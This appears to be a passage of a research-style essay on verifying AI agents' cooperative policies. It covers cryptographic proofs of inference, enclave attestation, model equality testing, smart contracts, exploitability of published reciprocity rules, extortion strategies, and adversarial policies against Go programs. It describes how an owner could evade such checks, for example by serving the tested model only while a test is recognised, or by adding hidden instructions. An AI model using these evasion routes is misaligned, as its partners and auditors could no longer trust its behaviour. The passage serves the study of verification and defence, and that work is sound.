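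1. Ann publishes a commitment to her weights, which fixes them much as a hash does.
2. Ben sends an input.
3. Ann runs the network and commits to the intermediate numbers in the calculation.
4. A set of equations links these numbers. All the equations hold only if Ann did every step correctly.
5. Random multipliers, which Ann couldn't predict when she made her commitments, combine the equations into a few sums.
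6. Ben checks the sums against the commitments.

The multipliers must be unpredictable, or Ann could choose errors that cancel out. Suppose three results should be 3, 7 and 2, but she claims 3, 8 and 2. With multipliers of 5, 11 and 4, the correct sum is 100 and hers is 111, so Ben catches the error. If she had known the multipliers, she could have raised the second number by 5 and lowered the first by 11, which would have kept the sum at 100. In Solberg's system, Sable, a false proof has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing per attempt.

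These proofs have become much cheaper. *DiFR* (2025) cites a compiler from that year that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token, a word or part of a word, from a network with 7 billion weights. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens per second for a 400-billion-weight network on one high-end graphics chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same network, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports. The machines differ, so the last column is only a rough comparison:

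| System | Weights in the network | Reported speed | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025 compiler** | 7 billion | One token in 2,646 seconds | 2,646 seconds |
| **VerInf** | 400 billion | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours | 51 seconds |
| **Sable** | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 0.023 seconds |
| **FlashProve** | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 110 tokens per second | 0.009 seconds |

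Proving still takes far more computing time than running the network. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as to compute them, and FlashProve uses roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software. The cost is already modest, though. Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents, so ten such decisions would cost 64 cents and take about 15 minutes to prove. FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests at once, and a batch of full-length requests takes nearly four minutes. Ben then needs another 17 seconds to check his proof.

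Checking only part of the calculation is faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares one such method with zkLLM, an older proof system that took 388 seconds for a network with 7 billion weights. In the partial check, the owner commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the network. Ben can check that path in about 12 milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker because he could miss an error elsewhere.

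### The network in the proof may not be the one people tested

Sable and FlashProve avoid the rounding problem by replacing the network with a version that uses only whole numbers, which can change its behaviour. For one 32-billion-weight network, Solberg found that the whole-number version's first choice of token matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. The whole-number versions of two related networks scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests, so a network can keep its general ability even when many of its individual choices change. An agent's decision to cooperate is one such choice, so an auditor has to test the version that will act.

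A similar gap appeared in FlashProve. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number network's first choice at every position. An honest owner using ordinary inference couldn't have proved any of those replies under the strict policy. A looser policy accepts some differences, but it also makes cheating easier for a dishonest owner.

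FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, and it covers only replies in which the network always picks the top-ranked token, not replies that involve chance. The team proved properties of the protocol in a formal language, but Help Net Security notes that the paper, the formal protocol and the working code may not match exactly. Sable covers replies that involve chance, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal all the weights, so Sable suits only networks whose weights are already public.

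*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove that a given network produced a reply, even a randomly sampled one, using ordinary serving software and without revealing weights or hidden instructions. Song is an independent researcher, and part of the argument that one version of the system keeps this information private is unfinished. If the claims hold up, owners would no longer have to serve a different network from the one they tested.

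### Trusting a chip instead of a proof

Attestation replaces most of the mathematics with trust in a hardware maker. The agent runs in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect an inspection to later behaviour:

1. The enclave starts up, and the hardware signs a measurement of the software it has loaded.
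2. The owner and the auditor check the signature, then send in the network and the audit in encrypted form.
3. The enclave runs the audit and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the network and the audit to the result.
4. Later, a user's enclave loads the network and stops if its hash doesn't match the published one.
5. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the network, the user's prompt and the audit result.

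An auditor could use this to test whether an agent reciprocates, without the owner revealing the weights or the auditor revealing the test questions. Partners could then check that the agent they meet is the one that passed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports considerable interest in proving which version of a model is running and describes this as feasible with current methods.

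In their prototype, Schnabl and colleagues ran a small language model in an Amazon enclave at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. By their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The enclave was therefore 2.2 times as expensive as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip. They report the second figure as 21.7, but that compares the ordinary processor with the graphics chip. They expect an overhead of as little as five times with graphics chips that support enclaves.

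These limits hardly affect a short rule. The machine in the prototype cost $0.38 an hour and could play millions of tit-for-tat moves in that time. But researchers have broken the guarantees of this kind of hardware in several ways, so a partner shouldn't rely on attestation alone when an owner has a lot to gain from cheating.

### Testing from outside

If the owner offers neither a proof nor an attestation, a partner can still compare the agent's replies with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem of testing whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied such a test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed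 statistically from those of the official models.

Failing the test can be good evidence of a substitution, although at that study's threshold an honest service would fail about one test in twenty by chance. According to the paper, passing doesn't prove that the service ran the right model throughout. The test can miss rare substitutions, just as a clean record can miss rare defections. An owner who can recognise the test can serve the right model until it ends, which makes the substitution an undetectable deviation.

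### False inputs and loaded dice

Ann could run exactly the network she published but add a hidden instruction to defect against Ben. A proof that she ran that network would be correct but wouldn't protect him. In Sable, Ben must therefore see the whole input, including any instructions from the owner, and reject a proof that covers text he hasn't seen.

A reciprocity rule also needs a true record of past moves. If Ann falsely tells her TFT program that Ben defected in round 6, it will follow its rule correctly and defect in round 7. Digital signatures can prevent this when the moves are messages. Ben signs "round 6, cooperate" with a secret key, and anyone can use his public key to check that the message came from him. Ann can't forge a signed defection, but she can claim that his message never arrived, so they also need a shared log or signed receipts. Signatures can't show whether a robot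 gave way at a door. An enclave might prove that a camera image went into the right network, but Ann could have placed a photograph in front of the camera.

Rules that use chance also need trustworthy random numbers. Suppose Ann's agent plays generous tit-for-tat, which forgives one defection in three at random. If she picks the random numbers, she can withhold forgiveness every time and call it bad luck. Ten refusals in a row would happen by chance 1.7 percent of the time, so Ben could suspect her of cheating but couldn't prove it.

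In Sable, the random numbers depend partly on a number that the client sends, which prevents Ann from choosing them. But with a simple public rule, if forgiveness depends only on Ben's number and public information, he can try numbers on his own computer until one gives forgiveness, which takes three attempts on average. A fair method is for Ann to publish the hash of a secret number first. Ben then sends his number, Ann reveals hers, and the two numbers together decide the result. Solberg notes that a server can also refuse to answer when it dislikes the outcome, so partners should count refusals.

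### Contracts that carry out the rule

None of these methods ensures that the output causes the action. A smart contract can, if the action is a payment. It is a program that can hold and pay out money on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep. Suppose Ann and Ben each deposit 2.5 points with a contract before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the contract gives a defector's deposit to the other player. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 points, while cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, cooperating now earns 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 points, while defecting earns 1. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

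A contract could also play TFT. It would store one bit, check whether Ben paid in the last round, and pay him or withhold the money. The contract's output is the payment, so there is no credibility gap between them. Every computer that checks the blockchain repeats the calculation, which is practical for a two-state rule but not for a network with billions of weights. The contract could check a proof about the network instead, but each of FlashProve's proofs is about 19 megabytes, and every computer would need at least 17 seconds to check it.

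Sun, Crapis and colleagues warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that existing commitment devices have problems with privacy and integrity, and that users and intermediaries can manipulate them. On a blockchain, for example, whoever orders the transactions can profit by adding or rearranging them. If Ben sends his move openly, that person might show it to Ann before she chooses hers. Both players can avoid this by first sending a hash of their move combined with a random string, then revealing the move and the string later. The contract should treat a refusal to reveal as a defection, or a player could withdraw after seeing the other's move.

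Contracts are less useful when cooperation means delivering goods or cleaning a river, because somebody has to report whether that happened, and the contract acts on the report even if it is false.

A contract that holds the money prevents a breach, while most proofs and logs only reveal one afterwards. How useful that evidence is depends on what the partner can still do with it. In a long game with ordinary stakes, Ben only needs to see Ann's move, but in a single round with high stakes, he needs protection beforehand. He could ask for the move and its proof together, with a contract that releases the money only when both are valid.

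### When the policy changes

A hash that matched yesterday doesn't show that the agent is running the same policy today, so Ben needs a new check each time it acts, such as a proof or attestation for every reply. A contract can't be replaced if its code allows no changes, but many contracts let their owner upgrade them, so a partner should check for this.

Owners also have good reasons to update an agent. A contract that nobody could change would preserve any fault in its rule, such as TFT's retaliation after accidents. Ann and Ben could instead agree that a new version takes effect only after ten rounds' notice. Ben would then have time to read the new version and leave if he didn't like it.

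If the rule is written in code, an inspector can compare the two versions line by line. Retraining a network may change billions of weights, and a list of those changes would tell the inspector very little. A proof can show that the owner followed a stated training procedure. For fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing network, *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that generating the proof took between 122 and 249 seconds and checking it took less than 4. The owner must also commit to the network, which took up to 554 seconds. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs of training more generally, the owner commits to the released weights once and can reuse that commitment in later audits. Such proofs may reveal that the owner trained the network on prohibited data, but they don't show that the new network still reciprocates, so someone has to test it again.

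### The DAO and Terra

All these methods require people to trust both that the checking mechanism works and that its result means what they expect in the setting where it is used. Two blockchain failures show the difference.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016, an attacker found that the contract sent out money before recording the withdrawal. When a payment arrived, the attacker's program requested another. The contract still had the old balance on record, so it paid again, and the attacker took about $50 million. Anyone could have read the code, and trying to prove that withdrawals never exceed a user's balance would have exposed the fault. Most of Ethereum's users later adopted a changed version of the blockchain to return the money. The outcome therefore depended on more than the code, because enough people acting together could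 override a contract that was supposed to be final.

Terra's code worked as its designers intended. Its currency, UST, was supposed to stay at $1 because holders could always exchange one UST for $1 worth of another currency, LUNA. When LUNA was worth $50, exchanging one UST created a fiftieth of a LUNA. When LUNA was worth 1 cent, it created 100 LUNA, which pushed the price down further. In 2022, people lost confidence in both currencies, which lost about $45 billion in value within a week. A proof that the exchange worked correctly wouldn't have helped holders, because they were relying on LUNA to keep its value, which the code couldn't ensure.

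A reciprocity rule can fail because it contains a bug or because the parties can act outside it. A bug might make a tit-for-tat contract treat a late payment as a defection, which careful reading or formal verification could reveal. Or the contract may work perfectly while one party harms the other in ways it doesn't cover.

Suppose Ann and Ben share an orchard, and Ann's agent promises to leave enough apples for the trees to recover as long as Ben's agent does the same. Ann's agent keeps the promise and gives a valid proof for every move, but Ann also sends in a second agent under another name to strip the trees. The proofs don't cover the second agent. Ben needs a promise from Ann herself that applies to everything she controls, and a way to find out which agents are hers.

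Standards for agent identity could help with this. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it, and the owner can sign the card. The signature shows who vouches for the agent, which also helps partners build a record of its conduct. Dafoe and colleagues note that reputation systems can depend on verifying identity. But a signed card doesn't show which policy will choose the agent's next move, though the owner could add the policy's hash to it. A card also can't show that an agent registered under a friend's name is Ann's.

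### What a written rule saves

It is easier to show that an output came from a written rule than from a learned one. When the rule is public and both players can see the moves, a player facing tit-for-tat doesn't need a proof, because he can work out from his own last move what tit-for-tat should have done. A written rule has no advantage in committing to a policy, since a hash works equally well for code and weights, and it doesn't help against false reports or a second agent.

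A proof that an agent followed a written rule is useful when its moves are secret. An owner might want to show a regulator that its agent followed TFT in 10,000 private trades without revealing the trades. Few people would bother to measure how long it takes to prove such a small, two-state rule, but one of Solberg's figures allows a rough estimate. Proving one step of a hash function takes 2.8 microseconds, and that step involves far more work than copying a bit. Sable could prove about 8,000 of these steps in the time it takes to prove one token from its 32-billion-weight network. This estimate leaves out the fixed overhead of any proof, and checking the signatures on the trades would probably take more computation than checking the rule.

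The saving matters most when agents make many small decisions. At 6.4 cents per decision, proving a network's moves makes sense for a $1,000 contract but not for a 5-cent trade. The saving will matter less as proofs get cheaper, and it already matters little to an owner willing to rely on attestation.

Much of the saving also disappears if the written rule relies on a large network to judge what the partner did, because a proof would then have to cover the network's judgement as well as the few lines that act on it. Proving only those lines would take the owner very little effort, but Ben would learn only that the agent punished him because its network had classified him as a defector.

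## Whether a published rule can be exploited

A partner that can read an agent's rule and check that the agent will follow it can also work out how far it can exploit the agent. Axelrod's second tournament was an early test of this. All 62 entrants had his analysis of the first tournament, so they knew how the winner, tit-for-tat (TFT), worked, and knew that their rivals did too. Anyone could enter TFT, but only Anatol Rapoport did, and he won again. The entrants didn't know which program they would meet in each game, so they could prepare for likely rules but not for a particular partner's rule.

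### Probing for lenient rules

Axelrod recommended forgiveness in his analysis of the first tournament. His best example was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. He had sent this program to the entrants as a sample, and it would have won if any of them had submitted it. Many entrants in the second tournament therefore wrote forgiving programs. Others expected this and wrote programs to exploit forgiveness.

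One of these, TESTER, defects in the first round to test its partner's response. If its partner ever defects, TESTER cooperates once and then plays TFT for the rest of the game. Otherwise, it cooperates twice and then defects in every other round. TRANQUILIZER usually cooperates for the first one or two dozen rounds before defecting, and defects more often if its partner keeps cooperating. As long as it averages at least 2.25 points a round, it never defects twice in a row or in more than a quarter of rounds. Against a partner that keeps cooperating after isolated defections, it can average up to 3.5 points a round and leave the partner with 2.25.

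The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered Tit for Two Tats, which came 24th. TESTER never defected twice in a row, so Tit for Two Tats never punished it. TESTER also exploited three programs that estimated how their partner responded to them and chose the best reply. It cooperated slightly more than half the time after they cooperated, so they calculated that they should keep cooperating. If they had defected in the second round, TESTER would have responded by cooperating.

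But the programs that tried to exploit lenient entrants did badly too, because many other programs punished them. TRANQUILIZER came 27th and TESTER 46th, and none of them finished near the top.

Some programs made random choices, so the result of one tournament could be due to luck. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. TFT won 63 percent of the runs, and a more elaborate variant of it won 31 percent. TESTER rose to 36th, still a poor result.

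TFT did less well in a field of 272 programs. Eleven of the top 16 had been trained, and these seemed to gain partly by exploiting weaker programs. The best entry from Axelrod's tournament, which wasn't TFT, came 16th. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) also found that TFT's success depends on the tournament's design, the payoffs and the measure of success. TFT therefore isn't always the highest scorer, but these results don't show that a partner who knows the rule can exploit it.

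### What the best reply earns

A partner who knows it is facing Tit for Two Tats can alternate between defecting and cooperating. The rule cooperates throughout, so the partner earns 5, 3, 5, 3 and so on, an average of 4 points a round. The rule's owner earns 0, 3, 0, 3, an average of 1.5. A longer game doesn't help the owner, because alternating beats steady cooperation at every discount factor δ.

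Against TFT, no partner can finish more than 5 points ahead (T − S), because the partner has to let TFT catch up before exploiting it again. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove a general version of this for a partner with unlimited patience who knows everything the rule will do. In any symmetric game with two moves, the partner's lead can't exceed the largest difference that one round can produce. The same limit holds in some larger games, including simple models of competing firms and shared resources, but not in rock-paper-scissors. There, a partner who has just played rock knows that a copying agent will play rock next. By playing paper, then scissors, then rock again, the partner wins every round. A designer who uses TFT in a new game therefore has to check that copying is still safe.

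A small lead isn't enough to make a rule worth publishing, however. A program that always defects never falls behind, but its partner's best reply is to defect as well. A designer should work out the partner's best reply to the published rule, then ask what the owner earns when the partner plays it. In a very long game, the averages per round are:

| Published rule | Partner's best reply | Partner earns | Owner earns |
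|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | Always defect | 5 | 0 |
| **Tit for Two Tats** | Alternate | 4 | 1.5 |
| **TFT that forgives half of defections** | Alternate | 3.25 | 2 |
| **TFT that forgives a quarter of defections** | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| **TFT** | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | Always defect | 1 | 1 |

Some forgiveness is therefore safe, and we can calculate how much. Suppose the rule cooperates after cooperation, and forgives a defection with probability g. By defecting, a partner gains at most 2 points in the current round. It also lowers the chance that the rule cooperates in the next round from 1 to g, which costs the partner at least 3(1 − g) points there, before discounting. No defection pays if

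3δ(1 − g) ≥ 2, which means g ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ).

In a very long game, δ is close to 1 and the limit is 1/3. The formula usually credited to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who studied generous tit-for-tat in 1992, gives the same limit for these payoffs. At δ = 0.9 the limit is 26 percent, and at δ = 2/3 no amount of forgiveness is safe.

A designer should keep g a little below the limit of 1/3. At exactly 1/3 in a very long game, alternating earns the partner the same average of 3 points per round as cooperating, but it cuts the owner's average to 2.17. Still, a version that forgave about one defection in three (g = 0.33) came third, one place above TFT, when Knight and colleagues added newer programs to Axelrod's field.

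Tit for Two Tats and generous Tit for Tat (TFT) both leave some defections unpunished. A partner who knows the rule can predict which defections Tit for Two Tats will ignore, but knows only the probability that generous TFT will forgive one. If that probability is low enough, the risk of retaliation still deters the partner from defecting.

### Extortion

A rule can also exploit the partner who reads it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described a family of rules called zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the algebra behind them. Each rule looks only at the previous round, yet it fixes a relation between the two players' long-run averages that the partner can't change. In the extortionate kind, that relation is

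owner's average − 1 = χ × (partner's average − 1),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. The owner takes χ times as much as the partner of whatever they earn above the 1 point that mutual defection pays.

Press and Dyson give an example with χ = 3. The rule cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the partner has exploited it and 7/26 after it has exploited the partner. It never cooperates after mutual defection. If the partner always cooperates, the rule cooperates in 7 of 11 rounds in the long run. The partner then averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 points, and the owner averages (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11 = 3.73. The partner can't do better, because any increase in its own average raises the owner's by three times as much.

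A partner that adapts only to raise its score will end up accepting these terms. In one simulation with χ = 5, the partner kept making small changes that raised its score, and in all ten runs it ended up with about 1.59 points a round while the extortioner got 3.94. Press and Dyson found no exceptions, but they didn't prove that this always happens.

A partner that recognizes extortion can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both sides, in the hope that the rule's owner will offer better terms. This makes sense only if the owner might change the rule, so publishing an extortionate rule that nobody can change makes it more effective. People seem to respond this way too. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When they knew their opponent was a program and the game was long enough, the extortionate program outscored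 a generous one. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged above 3 points.

Extortion fails against TFT. Press and Dyson show that TFT is itself a zero-determinant strategy, with χ = 1, which makes the two averages equal. Ueda (2021), in *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy*, finds that it has this property in exactly the games where it can't be beaten by more than one round's difference. If an extortioner with χ = 3 meets TFT, both relations have to hold, so the shared average s must satisfy

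s − 1 = 3(s − 1),

which is true only if s = 1. What happens in the game is that the extortioner sometimes defects after mutual cooperation, and TFT retaliates. Sooner or later both defect in the same round, and after that neither ever cooperates again. The extortioner's owner earns 1 point a round and could have had 3 by cooperating.

Two extortioners who play each other also end up with 1 point each. When Knight and colleagues added zero-determinant strategies to Axelrod's tournament field, their ranks varied widely, and a generous one came first. Extortion works only if the partner gives way. A partner that has published TFT and can't withdraw it won't give way, so the extortioner does best to cooperate. *Outlearning extortioners* makes a related argument that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness.

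Press and Dyson also prove that a partner gains nothing from remembering more of the game than the rule does. A partner that remembers 1,000 rounds can do no better against TFT than one that remembers only the last. An agent that keeps a running balance has a longer memory, and a partner may be able to manipulate it.

### Staying just under the threshold

Lerer and Peysakhovich's amTFT agent adds up what its partner has gained by deviating, and punishes only when the total passes a threshold. If the threshold is 2 in Coins and the blue player knows this, blue can take two red coins, each worth 1 point to it, and then stop. The total never passes 2, so the agent loses 4 points without retaliating.

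Blue can't keep doing this if the agent's estimates are right. The balance doesn't fade with time, so blue's net gain from unpunished deviations can never exceed 2 points. Cooperative players score about 68 points each in a game, so the owner loses little by publishing the threshold.

A fading balance would be much easier to exploit. A designer might want one because small errors in the estimates add up, and an agent that never forgets them may eventually punish an innocent partner. If the balance shrank by 5 percent per step, as old offences do in Eccles and colleagues' niceness score, blue could take a red coin every 14 steps. Just after each coin, the balance would be at most

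1/(1 − 0.95¹⁴) = 1.95,

which is still under the threshold. In a game of 500 steps, blue could take about 35 red coins and cost the agent 70 points, more than a cooperative player normally earns in the whole game.

Blue can also take more than the threshold allows if the value estimates are wrong. The balance falls when blue makes a move that loses it points, so blue can look for harmless moves that the agent's network wrongly counts as losses. Suppose the network estimates that a harmless detour loses blue 0.1 points. Ten detours then earn blue enough credit for a red coin. If blue can make one detour every five steps, it can take ten coins in 500 steps, and the agent loses 20 points while the balance ends where it began. A partner who has the agent's networks can search for such moves before the game starts, but an auditor who reads only the written rule won't find them.

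Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest testing for weaknesses like these by holding the agent fixed and training a new, selfish learner against it. In Coins, learners trained against amTFT learned to cooperate, while those trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. This is encouraging, but the learners started from scratch and had to find any weakness by trial and error. A partner who can study the agent's networks may find one that the learners missed.

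### Secret thresholds and random ones

Keeping the threshold secret would hide from blue how much it can steal without being punished, but also undermine the threat, which deters only partners who know about it. Blue couldn't tell an agent that punishes the first stolen coin from one that never punishes. An honest partner would also have less reason to trust the agent, because the owner could set the threshold so low that tiny errors trigger punishment.

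An unpublished rule may not stay secret, either. The strategy TESTER needed only one defection to find out whether its partner would retaliate at once. A partner that plays many games with the same agent can gradually take more until the agent punishes it, then tell others the limit.

A better option is to publish the probability of each threshold but keep the chosen threshold secret. Suppose the agent picks a threshold of 0, 1, 2 or 3 at random before the game, each with probability 1/4. Punishment lowers blue's payoff by a little more than α times the balance, and the published α is 2.

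If blue learns the threshold in advance, it takes that many coins and gains 1.5 points on average. If blue knows only the odds, the first coin gains it 1 point but has a 1 in 4 chance of triggering a punishment that takes away 2, so blue expects to gain 0.5. A second coin isn't worth the risk. It has a 1 in 3 chance of triggering a punishment that takes away slightly more than 4 points, though blue would then know that the threshold is 1 and could safely take one more coin. The second coin is therefore worth slightly less than 1 − 4/3 + 1/3 = 0 points on average.

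Hiding the draw cuts blue's expected gain by two-thirds, and with α = 4 even the first coin isn't worth taking. But Lerer and Peysakhovich note that false accusations do more harm when α is higher.

This arrangement keeps most of the credibility that full secrecy would lose, because a partner can still calculate that cooperation is its best reply. The partner also has to trust that the draw was fair. The hashed secret number that makes generous TFT's forgiveness fair would work here too, but the owner can't reveal its number until the game is over. The partner can't check the draw until then, which may be too late in a single game with high stakes.

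### Whether a network is safer because nobody can read it

Research on adversarial policies suggests that a network isn't safer than a published rule just because nobody can read it, even if the rule gives a partner something to plan around. Adversarial policies are agents that an attacker trains to make one particular agent fail. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Gleave and colleagues with the idea and notes that the attack doesn't require access to the victim's observations, actions or rewards. The attacker's agent makes the victim fail through its own moves in the game.

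The best-known example of an exploited system is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that beat it in more than 97 percent of games by leading it into serious blunders. Amateurs can easily beat these adversaries, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). The same attack worked on other strong Go programs without further training of the adversaries, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

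*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether better training could fix the problem. The attackers could run the network on any position but couldn't see its weights. One defence added positions from the known attack to KataGo's training. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training it won 92 percent of games, using 8 percent as much computing as the defence had. The second defence trained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and counter-attack. A new variant of the attack beat the resulting program 90 percent of the time, using 26 percent as much computing as had gone into the program. Replacing KataGo's network with a different type didn't stop the attacks either.

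*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of several training methods in a two-player game. The researchers fixed each trained policy and trained an exploiter against it. Policies trained against other players were generally harder to exploit than those from single-player training, but the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every policy.

An opponent in Go always has a reason to look for a weakness, because one player's win is the other's loss, whereas a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma who already earns 3 points a round from cooperation has less to gain. The direct evidence on reciprocating agents is also more favourable. Besides the amTFT result, Piche and colleagues' language model withstood a selfish learner that trained to beat it. But these agents have faced much less determined attacks than KataGo, which also looked unbeatable until somebody trained an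 adversary specifically against it.

Attacks on Go programs need a lot of practice. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries took the equivalent of 500 days of training on a single graphics chip to win 60 percent of its games at a moderate setting. A partner that meets an agent only once, and has never had a copy to practise on, can't train this way, so an owner can get some protection by limiting how often outsiders may query the agent. The protection is incomplete because the partner may be able to practise on a similar network and find an attack that also works on the agent. Hiding the weights adds little if the partner can still play the agent as often as it likes.

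With TFT, the partner's computing power makes no difference, because the 5-point limit covers every possible sequence of moves. The owner of a trained network has no such limit to rely on. The owner can train adversaries against the network before releasing it, and should give them at least as much computing power as a hostile partner could use. Even if they find no way to exploit the network, a partner with more computing power or a different method may still find one.

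## Whether partners cooperate more when they know the rule

Even a partner that doesn't want to exploit an agent may not benefit from reading the agent's rule, because the partner still has to work out which response is best for it and then stick to that response. Axelrod's argument for clarity depends on partners being able to do both.

### A learner that never read the rule

When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained selfish learners against fixed agents in Coins, they were also testing whether amTFT could teach a partner to cooperate. They called the fixed agent the Teacher and the new network the Learner, which never saw the Teacher's code or networks. The scores below come from their tournament and show what each Teacher's policy rewards:

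| Teacher | What the Learner came to do | Partner's score for cooperating | Partner's score for selfish play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperative** | Exploit the Teacher | 68 | 109 |
| **Always selfish** | Play selfishly, after much slower training | −56 | 2 |
| **amTFT** | Cooperate | 65 | 32 |

In each case, the Learner found the more profitable way to play, possibly with very little information. If it saw only the current board, as the original Coins networks did, it couldn't remember taking the Teacher's coins or tell whether the Teacher was punishing it. It could still learn that taking them tended to lower its later rewards.

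The Learner would have learned the same thing from an unreadable network that behaved exactly like amTFT, so consistent behaviour can replace a readable rule when a partner has enough practice. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their original Coins networks for 40,000 games of about 500 steps each. Even if the Learner needed only 1 percent as many games, that would be 400, far more than a partner gets if it meets an agent only once.

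Delayed punishment also makes learning harder. The Coins networks discounted future rewards by 2 percent per step, so a loss 60 steps away counted for 30 percent of its value. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried the same experiment in Pong, but deterring selfish play required more patient learners, and the training method became unstable. A partner who can read about a punishment in advance doesn't have to learn about it from delayed losses.

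### Learners that could read each other

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, gave two learning agents full access to each other's policies. They played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 30 each for mutual cooperation and 10 each for mutual defection. If only one defects, it gets 40 and the other gets 0. Each policy consists of four probabilities:

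- how often the agent predicts its partner's move before choosing its own;
- how often it cooperates when it makes no prediction;
- how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation;
- how often it cooperates after predicting defection.

The agents could learn policies including the ε-grounded FairBot, which usually simulates its partner and copies the result. After each round, they adjusted their probabilities slightly in the direction that would raise their own scores.

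Two simple learners ended up always defecting, even when Hutter started them close to the ε-grounded FairBot, with the first three probabilities at about 95 percent and the last at about 5 percent. They cooperated for a few hundred adjustments, and then cooperation declined.

Against a partner with exactly these starting probabilities, an agent averages 28.5 points by cooperating unconditionally, 23.1 by keeping the starting policy and 12.9 by always defecting. Keeping the starting policy earns less than unconditional cooperation because an occasional random defection enters the chain of predictions and triggers retaliation. Each learner therefore moves towards unconditional cooperation. Once one has moved far enough, the other can earn up to 40 points by defecting, and cooperation collapses.

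The agents could predict each other perfectly, but each treated the other's policy as fixed when it changed its own, so neither took into account that becoming more lenient would lead the other to defect. If Hutter had fixed one of the policies, the other agent's leniency would have done no harm. This favours rules that stay the same, although a network that is no longer being trained would work as well as hand-written code.

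Hutter also tested learners that take their partner's learning into account. An ordinary learner adjusts its own probabilities, θ₁, to increase its expected score V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ stands for the partner's current probabilities. A method called LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η × the direction that raises the partner's score).

The added term is the partner's expected next adjustment, and η sets its size. Because that adjustment depends on θ₁, the agent benefits from giving its partner a reason to cooperate. Two LOLA agents averaged 29.8 of a possible 30 points when η was three times the partner's real step size, but only 23.9 when it was 30 times as large.

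The same skill can help an agent bully its partner. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best by going straight while the other swerves. When a LOLA agent with η = 3 played one with η = 1, the first averaged 33 points and the second 9.8. When both agents used a simplified version of the method with a large η, each could calculate that the other would swerve, so both went straight and crashed.

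A partner therefore needs to understand how its own policy will affect the agent's, and an accurate copy of the agent's policy isn't enough for that. Language models can read short strategies fairly accurately, but that doesn't show they would choose good replies to those strategies.

### People who know the rule

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told people that they would play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer that followed Grim. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best reply to Grim is to always cooperate if δ is above 1/2 and always defect if it is below. A player who has already defected should keep defecting, because Grim will never cooperate again.

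Only 1 to 3 percent of participants behaved exactly as the theory predicts, and 3 to 8 percent did so at least 95 percent of the time. This doesn't mean that people ignored the rule. In an earlier version of the paper, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) reported that people cooperated more in the first round than the theory predicts, and that they cooperated more when the game was likely to last longer, as they should. Some people cooperated and later defected, perhaps because they expected the game to end. Others defected and then tried cooperating again, which is harder to explain. People who did better on a measure of cognition made this second mistake less often.

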